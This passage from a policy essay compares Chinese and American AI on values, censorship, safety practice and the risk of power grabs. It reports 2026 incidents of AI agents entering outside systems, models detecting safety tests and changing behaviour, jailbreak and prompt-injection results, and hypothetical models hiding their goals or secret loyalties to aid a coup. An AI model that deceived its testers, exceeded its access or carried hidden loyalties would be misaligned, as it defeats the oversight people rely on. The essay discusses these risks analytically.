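The models' verdicts varied a lot between languages, but their reasoning varied much less. Qwen3.5 used mostly utilitarian reasoning, weighing consequences, in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Hindi was the only language in which it relied more on duties. The moral values of each language's speakers were weak predictors of the models' decisions.

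So a recent Chinese model doesn't switch to a distinctly Chinese morality when it works in Chinese. Farid and colleagues associate its way of reasoning with the West. That is more debatable, since the Chinese philosopher Mozi judged actions by their consequences in the fifth century BC. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) offer some further support for Haslett in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They gave a political questionnaire to seven open models, including Qwen3, in 14 languages, and the larger models leaned consistently towards the libertarian left.

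Other results are mixed, so if models have a national style, it isn't a reliable one. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen matched Chinese culture on every measure, but DeepSeek looked more like the American models on "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal power. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compares Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote about success and failure with more intense emotion, as one might expect from American culture. But ERNIE was more likely to treat a big smile as ideal, the reverse of the usual difference between the two cultures.

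### Politicians and dissidents

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, much as an ordinary user might. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how positively the description portrayed the person. They chose this method over a survey because a model's answers to direct questions about its opinions can change with the wording. They ran the tests in up to six languages in November and December 2024.

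Western models described people associated with human rights, equality and minorities relatively positively, while Chinese models described critics of China particularly negatively. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models working in Chinese with American models working in English. The people whom the American models described more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

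That comparison changes both the country and the language, so it can't show which of them matters. The regional differences also looked much like the differences between languages. The most obvious split was between models from Arab countries and all the others, not between China and the West.

Models from the same country differed too. According to Dolan, Google's Gemini strongly favoured progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tended towards conservative nationalism. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's model. We would expect such differences if companies put their own values into their models. They also make "American values" hard to define, since an American AGI could come from either Google or xAI.

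*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 39 questions about each of the world's current leaders. It used the same questions in English and Mandarin to separate the effect of language from that of a model's country of origin, and turned the answers into a score from −1 to 1. The table shows how much higher each model's average score was for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones.

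| Model | Developer's country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

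In English, the two Chinese models favoured democratic leaders more strongly than most of the American ones did. This preference was weaker in Mandarin for six of the eight models, including three American ones, and it weakened most in the French model. Claude and Grok refused many of the questions, so their figures are less reliable. The team also asked for role models of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. On average, 36% of the political figures the models named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin.

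The Chinese models didn't stand out in English, as they should have if the country of origin decided a model's values. Waight's findings suggest that the shift in Mandarin may occur because a model trained on a lot of Chinese state media tends to echo it when writing in Chinese.

### Censorship

Origin matters much more on subjects that the CCP censors. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

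Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu think the law is an important cause. If Chinese models were simply worse, or had been trained on different text, they should have done badly on every question, but on less sensitive topics they were much closer to the American models. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. But ChatGLM is only one model, with an academic background, and Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

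Newer Chinese models still censor criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will write political claims that someone could use in an influence campaign. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests for harmless claims but only 18% of those for claims critical of China. The gap was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China (83%) than when they were harmless (70%).

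Chinese models may also be replacing refusals with answers that promote the government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, asked nine small models to describe politically sensitive pictures and people. They counted refusals separately from answers that promoted the government's version, such as calling the detention camps in Xinjiang vocational training centres. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while these answers became more common. The generations also differ in size and design, so the trend may not come from a change of policy at Alibaba. Users who get a fluent answer may not realise they should look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

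The language of the prompt mattered here as well. Prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the government's line, including for the American and French models. Chinese models gave such answers between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which of two AI judges scored them.

### How both findings can be true

Chinese and American developers train their models on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to make them helpful and harmless, so their models probably have similar views on divorce and corporal punishment. Chinese regulators have little reason to interfere with those views, because their checks focus on how a model answers politically sensitive questions. The resulting Chinese model has fairly American everyday morals, but it refuses to discuss certain subjects or gives the CCP's account of them.

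Two other tests show that the censorship can be narrow. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions sensitive in the United States. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models failed to answer only 18 of 23,736 questions because of content filters. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

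The division between everyday morals and sensitive politics isn't perfect. When Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, Qwen 2.5 still favoured China. Its bias was strongest in sovereignty disputes, but on average it was as strong on dull subjects, such as trade and maritime boundaries, as on politically heated ones. At least one Chinese company's model therefore favours China well beyond the topics censors usually care about.

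Premise 2, read as a claim about models, is therefore partly right. It is wrong about most of what people ask a chatbot. Someone in Nairobi who wants advice about a divorce, for example, will probably get much the same answer from DeepSeek as from ChatGPT. But it is right about free expression and criticism of rulers, which are central to liberal values. Differences on these topics would matter more if AI were writing a country's schoolbooks or doing research for its newspapers. Horowitz's worry about "encoded values" is reasonable if he means these differences, but exaggerated if he means that a Chinese model's morality is foreign throughout.

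The survey results give little reason for comfort about a Chinese AGI. A model that rates care highly on a scale of 1 to 5 might still help the police find a dissident if they asked. The censorship results don't settle this either, because a model that won't discuss Tiananmen might or might not help to crush the next protest. Researchers have mostly measured how models respond to questions about politics, whereas the danger from AGI would come mostly from its actions.

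Whether another country could use a Chinese model without its censorship depends on whether the censorship is in the model itself or only in the developer's online service. Some of it is only in the service. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the financial questions through its developer's service, including six non-political ones about Nintendo, but answered all 20 through another provider. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 conflicts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that other models trained on R1's answers also censor their answers, which suggests that R1's censorship comes from its training. But in the comparison on 100 sensitive Chinese questions, the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service answered much like the Western models. If Amazon's copy is typical, an American company can run a Chinese model without most of the CCP's influence.

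## Whether a model would hold the intended values at all

Developers can train a model to avoid the subject of Tiananmen or to discuss it freely, but that doesn't mean they can choose its goals. A model might give every answer its developers wanted and still pursue something else once it had the chance. If so, we could infer little about what it would do from the values of the country that built it. Premise 2, read as a claim about the model, therefore rests on the assumption that alignment works.

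Max Tegmark raised this objection to Amodei's entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark is an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it, so whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it. He calls the AGI contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother rather than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hoped for.

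He complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The man would still be a Nazi, but he would pass any test based on asking him questions. Similarly, a model could defend free speech whenever a researcher asks about it without valuing free speech.

Some companies might reply that they have a plan for controlling AGI but want to keep it from competitors. Tegmark doesn't believe this, because a company that lost the race would much rather see its rival's AGI under control than see AGI take over. His argument is good for a complete solution but weaker for partial methods, which a company might keep secret because they also make its products more useful.

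In 2024 there was fairly little evidence that models would act against their developers' intentions. One reader of Tegmark's essay checked the paper on AI deception that it cites and thought only two of the paper's examples supported Tegmark's argument. In some of the others, the developers hadn't tried to prevent deception.

The evidence from 2026 is harder to dismiss. In tests that year, AI agents from several American companies entered outside computer systems, and the developers judged some of this behaviour misaligned. The most serious case involved OpenAI's agents. Amodei wrote that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage, and that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

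OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said of his company, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

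All of these developers work in a liberal democracy, yet their agents didn't have the intended goals. This doesn't show that American agents are worse than Chinese ones, because American companies have the most capable agents and may also disclose more of what goes wrong.

### Total and partial failure

Whether a model's origin matters depends on how badly alignment fails. If a superintelligence ends up with goals unrelated to what its developers wanted, and nobody can stop it, it makes no difference whether the developers worked in San Francisco or Hangzhou, or how good a constitution they wrote for it.

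Alignment could also fail partially. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page describes a scale with three degrees of loss of control, called deviation, bounded and strict. At the milder end, a system might keep most of what its developers taught it but go wrong in unusual situations. If a model that learned to respect people's choices took its training too far, it might help people do things that are bad for them, while a model that learned to protect the CCP's rule might treat a complaint about a hospital as subversion. Both would have failed, but most people would rather live with the first. Careful developers also make a difference, because they catch more mistakes before release and give a system less access to things it could damage.

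The 2026 incidents were partial failures, since people regained control and the damage was small. Amodei worries that a disposition that does little harm in today's agents could be disastrous in much more capable ones. A partial failure in an AGI could therefore become a total one if the AGI helped to build a superintelligence and passed the fault on to it.

To see how far Tegmark's objection goes, suppose an aligned American superintelligence would be worth 100 points to humanity, an aligned Chinese one 40, and a total failure 0. If both countries have a 20% chance of total failure, the expected values are 80 and 32. If both have a 90% chance, they are 10 and 4. The American system's expected value is still two and a half times as high, but its advantage has shrunk from 48 points to 6. Cutting America's risk from 90% to 80% would add 10 points, more than the 6 humanity would gain from having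 an American system instead of a Chinese one.

So someone who expects alignment to fail should still prefer American AGI if premise 3 is true, but should care more about how carefully people build AGI than about where. The preference reverses only if China is much more likely to succeed at alignment. With these numbers, a 70% risk of failure in America and a 20% risk in China would give the American system an expected value of 30 points and the Chinese one 32. If an aligned Chinese superintelligence were worth 80 points instead of 40, a much smaller difference in risk would reverse the preference.

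A comment on *The Hopium Wars* suggests that this is where Tegmark and Amodei really disagree. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5% to 25%. The commenter guesses that Amodei would put the chance of more or less permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it, whereas people who worry most about losing control tend to think authoritarianism much less likely. Two people with different estimates could agree on every premise and still want opposite policies.

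### Which country's developers are more careful?

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, but others have made similar complaints. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them. But compliance was patchy elsewhere too, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had published its own risk strategy and test results.

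In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

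CAISI is not neutral. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to attribute to national bias.

It's less clear what the result shows about alignment. A model that helps any criminal who words a request cleverly is too obedient, which is nearly the opposite of having goals of its own. The test is better evidence about the developer. DeepSeek either didn't try very hard to make its model refuse or wasn't very good at it, and either way it seems less likely to get something harder right.

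Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But the model never refused to develop working attacks when the task didn't sound malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese ones.

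British and American testers examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the same month and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This doesn't show that American models are safer, because the testers had switched off part of the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses direct harmful requests, but *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found its safeguards still brittle.

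Chinese developers also release many of their best models with open weights, so other people can remove any safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American companies were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese companies went ahead with theirs. Z.ai, however, held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was reporting a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

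Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Tegmark chairs the institute but was not on the panel. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). None of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published a full safety framework. The reviewers called leaving the largest risks to the government "complete passivity".

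The top American companies lead the Chinese ones, but not every Western company does. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI, and the index found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Mistral, which is French, came last. No company scored above a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Employees can also raise the alarm more freely in America than in China. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 and wrote publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, still a manager at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The index urges all three Chinese companies to set up and publicise whistleblower policies. It also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so American openness has limits. But a Chinese engineer who posted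 what Coxon did would take a much bigger risk.

### Would the CCP stop a dangerous system sooner?

The best argument for China depends on the CCP's fear of losing power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the party is very afraid of somebody using AI to usurp its authority. He pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of China's top seven officials, who said that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expects the party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

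In June 2026 a writer on LessWrong used Shih's remarks to argue that China might handle a rogue superintelligence better than America would. The writer reasons that the CCP treats every independent source of power as a threat, so it should see a superintelligence as one too. On this view, the more obsessed with power you think the party is, the more you should expect it to act. The writer adds that Beijing already accepts slower progress in AI to pursue other goals. It has turned away advanced Nvidia chips to develop its own, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

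The American government sounds much less willing to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. OpenAI's partial pause shows that a company can stop on its own, but it came after the incident.

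Communists aren't the only ones who fear losing control, however; Tegmark points out that military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology either. The CCP also wants the benefits of AI. Patel reminded Shih that after DeepSeek's success, Xi Jinping met the company's founder and called for faster technological progress, and Chinese technology companies adopted DeepSeek's model as quickly as they could.

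A bigger problem is that the brakes are meant to catch subversive content. When Patel asked what would make someone at DeepSeek pull the plug, Shih's example was content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned model might produce no such content. If it had its own goals and understood its situation, it would have good reason to appear politically loyal until nobody could switch it off.

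Chinese regulators have mostly concentrated on content. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 focused mainly on deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, rather than on whether safety test results were reliable. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, had a benchmark covering topics such as "appeal for power", but *ChinAI #343* notes that the benchmark's published update for early 2025 reported only how often models made things up.

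This has begun to change. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the academy added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026. In July, Xi spoke publicly about AI "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, it was unclear whether he meant misalignment as AI safety researchers use the term. By September, Concordia was reporting that China's AI regulator had also raised loss of control as a risk.

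Even a party that understood the danger would need to be told when a model showed signs of it. An engineer who reports that an important model is behaving strangely may delay a project that senior officials want finished, and those officials have their own reasons not to pass the report on. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness that turned out to be COVID-19. The LessWrong post concedes that a Chinese whistleblower would have to speak "up" to superiors and not "out" to the public, and that this works only if a superior is willing to listen.

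It also matters who is in charge. Shih ranks Ding in the top quarter of China's leadership as a choice to oversee AI. But he also says Xi trusts some officials despite their poor records, perhaps because weak officials depend on him. One of Shih's examples is He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, whom Shih blames for a property bubble in Tianjin that left a district of empty office towers.

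If Xi were convinced that a system was dangerous, he could probably shut it down faster than an American president could, because he would face no lawsuits or lobbying. But America is more likely to discover the danger, because its companies test more, its researchers publish more and its employees can complain in public. Discovery has to come first, and it is the harder step when a model hides its goals. That favours America, but only if someone there is then willing to stop. If the danger is obvious, the CCP's speed might well matter more.

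### Does censorship teach a model to deceive?

People who favour American AI sometimes add that censorship will make Chinese models more dangerous. They argue that rewarding a model for giving false accounts of Tiananmen or Xinjiang makes it better at lying in general, and that it will later use this skill to hide its own goals.

The LessWrong writer looked for evidence of this and found none. In the most recent comparison of open models the writer found, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. The only American models included, two from OpenAI, had rates of about 47% and 59%. That comparison measured how often models deceive, but a model that rarely lies could still be good at it. In a game that tests this skill by having players hide their roles, Claude 3.7 did best and GPT-4o came second, ahead of all the Chinese models. Those models are now old, and more capable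 models may simply play better, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of censorship.

The closest newer result, reported in The Next Web, is that Chinese models can recognise safety tests and change their behaviour. This is worrying because it makes the tests less reliable, but researchers had already seen the same behaviour in Western models, which are not trained in CCP censorship. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that censorship is the cause.

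The kind of censorship a model has learned also matters. When DeepSeek replies that a subject is beyond its scope, it withholds information, but the user can see that it is refusing. American models do much the same when someone asks how to make drugs. Fluent answers that follow the Chinese government's line, like those of newer Qwen models, are worse, though the model may only be repeating its training text.

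The most suggestive evidence comes from an audit of DeepSeek that the LessWrong writer mentions in a reply to a reader. The auditors found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was left out of its final answer or reworded there. A model that does this has learned to keep something from the user, which is at least part of what deception requires. But the developer wants this material hidden, and the audit does not show that the model would hide anything from the developer.

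Researchers could test the claim properly by training two copies of the same model, one with political censorship and one without, and comparing how honest they are about unrelated subjects, such as whether they had finished a task. If the censored copy lied more often or more convincingly, the CCP's content rules would be a safety problem even for people who never ask a chatbot about China.

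## Whether those who control an American AI would act on liberal values

If alignment works, an American AGI will do what the people in charge of it want. Whether it serves liberal values then depends on who those people are and who can stop them, the questions raised by the second and third readings of premise 2. Until now, rulers who wanted to do something terrible have needed many people to help them, but AI could reduce that need.

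### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to jail an opponent on invented charges needs police to make the arrest, a prosecutor to bring the case and guards to keep the cell locked. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or deliberately do the job badly, and rulers hold back many orders because they know this.

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up within a week, although his troops still held the capital.

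Donald Trump ran into the same problem after he lost the 2020 election. He asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" 11,780 votes and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes for Joe Biden. Both refused. When he considered putting an ally in charge of the Justice Department to pursue his claims of fraud, its leaders threatened to resign together, and he backed down. It is therefore plausible that a president would lose an election and try to stay in office. Trump's attempt failed largely because people whose help he needed refused to give it.

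Rulers also need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep its people employed and reasonably cooperative, whereas one funded by oil can ignore them more. If AGI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few owners of data centres, and a strike like the one in Berlin would hardly hurt it.

AI would remove some of these checks sooner than others. An obedient model could already do work that human staff might resign over or report to journalists, such as drafting pretexts for a president's actions and searching officials' messages for signs of disloyalty. Arrests are harder to automate, so police and soldiers will keep their power to refuse until robots or drones can replace them.

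Anthropic's point about the CCP's human enforcers applies to any autocracy, as Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay. In a passage quoted by the medical historian Mike Magee, he writes that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that an autocracy with AI would escape those limits. A democracy may depend even more on officials who will refuse orders, because judges have no force of their own to enforce a ruling against the president. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A ruling against him holds only if officials obey the court instead of him, and an AI that replaced them might not obey the court.

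To remain a liberal democracy, the United States would need something to replace those refusals as a check on the president. Courts would need people or machines to carry out their rulings even when the president objected, and elections would have to take place before he could make them meaningless. Either control of the AI would also have to be divided so that nobody could command all of it, or the AI would have to refuse unlawful orders.

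### American checks in 2025

The best-known measure of whether such checks work comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with individual rights, equality before the law and limits on the executive. Experts on each country, typically five or more per question, supply most of the ratings behind it. America's score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score. Only 36 of the index's more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop.

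Much of the fall was in the checks that the institutional reading relies on. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, the score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over 100 years. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The score for judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

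V-Dem's report also says the administration dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies and removed senior people from the armed forces, the FBI and the Justice Department who were not personally loyal to Trump. He pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. If 2020 happened again, fewer officials might refuse, and anyone willing to help could hope for a pardon.

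Other ratings show a much smaller decline than V-Dem's 24%. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) puts America at 81 out of 100, down from 84, a fall of less than 4%. That is America's lowest score since this scale began in 2002, but Freedom House, an American non-profit, still rates the country Free, and it gives China 9. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which Pew Research Center compares with the other two, fell by less than 3%, from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

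V-Dem and Freedom House agree that American democracy has declined but disagree on how much. This may be because V-Dem's index puts more weight on limits on the executive, where most of the change happened. Another possible reason is that many of V-Dem's experts are academics, and the administration has been in open conflict with universities. Asking five experts does little to correct a bias that all five share. Still, Freedom House also blames gridlock in Congress and presidents acting alone, and its score for the United States has dropped 12 points in two decades under both parties, so academics' conflict with Trump does not explain the whole decline.

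On any of these measures, America remains much freer than China. That helps premise 3, but the institutional reading requires checks strong enough to restrain a president who has AGI, and America's could be stronger than China's and still fail to do that. Elections may be in better shape than the other checks. V-Dem rates them only in election years, so its 2025 score reflects the 2024 vote, which it considers free and fair. V-Dem's Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterms "a critical test", and V-Dem has not yet published its scores for them.

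### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The first big fight over who sets the limits on a government's AI began in the autumn of 2025. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence and planning when it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

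In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains that "lawful" was not enough because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A human analyst could never read them all, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. Magee recounts that an immigration agent in Maine told a woman who was filming that she was now in a database as a domestic terrorist. The agent may have been bluffing, but AI would make such a database easy to build and use.

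Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mostly because today's models are too unreliable. He accepts that they may one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable. But weapons that worked perfectly would let a president do without soldiers. If reliability were the only problem, there would be no case against the weapons when they were most dangerous to democracy. Amodei partly addresses this danger when he says they need oversight because they lack the judgement of professional troops.

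The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, since the president, unlike Amodei, was elected. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military, and says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Congress could settle by law how far the government may watch its own citizens, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would have to decide.

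Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to force it to provide Claude under a law for essential industries. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

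Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism. She noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. But she also said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

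On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority also concluded Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

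Lin's order against the first designation still stands, but the second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The Pentagon did not wait for the courts. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it was speeding up the move of its classified AI work off Anthropic.

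The ban shows that an American company can defy its government, sue it and win at least part of the case. It also shows that a company's restrictions would do little to stop a president who refuses to accept losing an election, since such a president would probably ignore them too. The limits on Claude's military use were only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

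A model's own refusals don't depend on the president's good faith, but the appeals court counted them as part of the risk. Its majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery. Part of its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had examined an incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. If the ruling stands, a developer could lose its military customers for training its model to refuse unlawful orders.

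Other developers might accept that risk. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the two limits Anthropic refused to drop. Either the wording of OpenAI's contracts gives the Pentagon more freedom, or, as Lin concluded, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic more than to the limits.

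### How a few people could take over

Someone other than the president could seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) say they think heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies could each use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy.

The simplest way is for a head of state to have the armed forces adopt AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. The losing president in the test case would be in this position if his AI could also command robots and drones, and he would not have to persuade any generals.

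Someone at a company could do it more quietly by training a model to appear law-abiding while secretly working for them. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army might test the system, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of weapons. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Anthropic couldn't access it once the government had it. These concessions are reassuring about Anthropic, but a secret loyalty would already be in the model on delivery, and nobody can yet inspect a black-box model and rule one out.

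The remaining risk in the paper is exclusive access. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan, hack and design weapons before others had anything comparable. This complicates the case for a large American lead. America could have a long lead over China while dozens of its institutions share the best systems, but if one company or one office in Washington holds the lead, other Americans are as far behind it as the Chinese are. Merging the American companies into a single government project to beat China would increase the risk.

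Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Each measure would replace part of the check that existed when a coup needed the help of people who could refuse.

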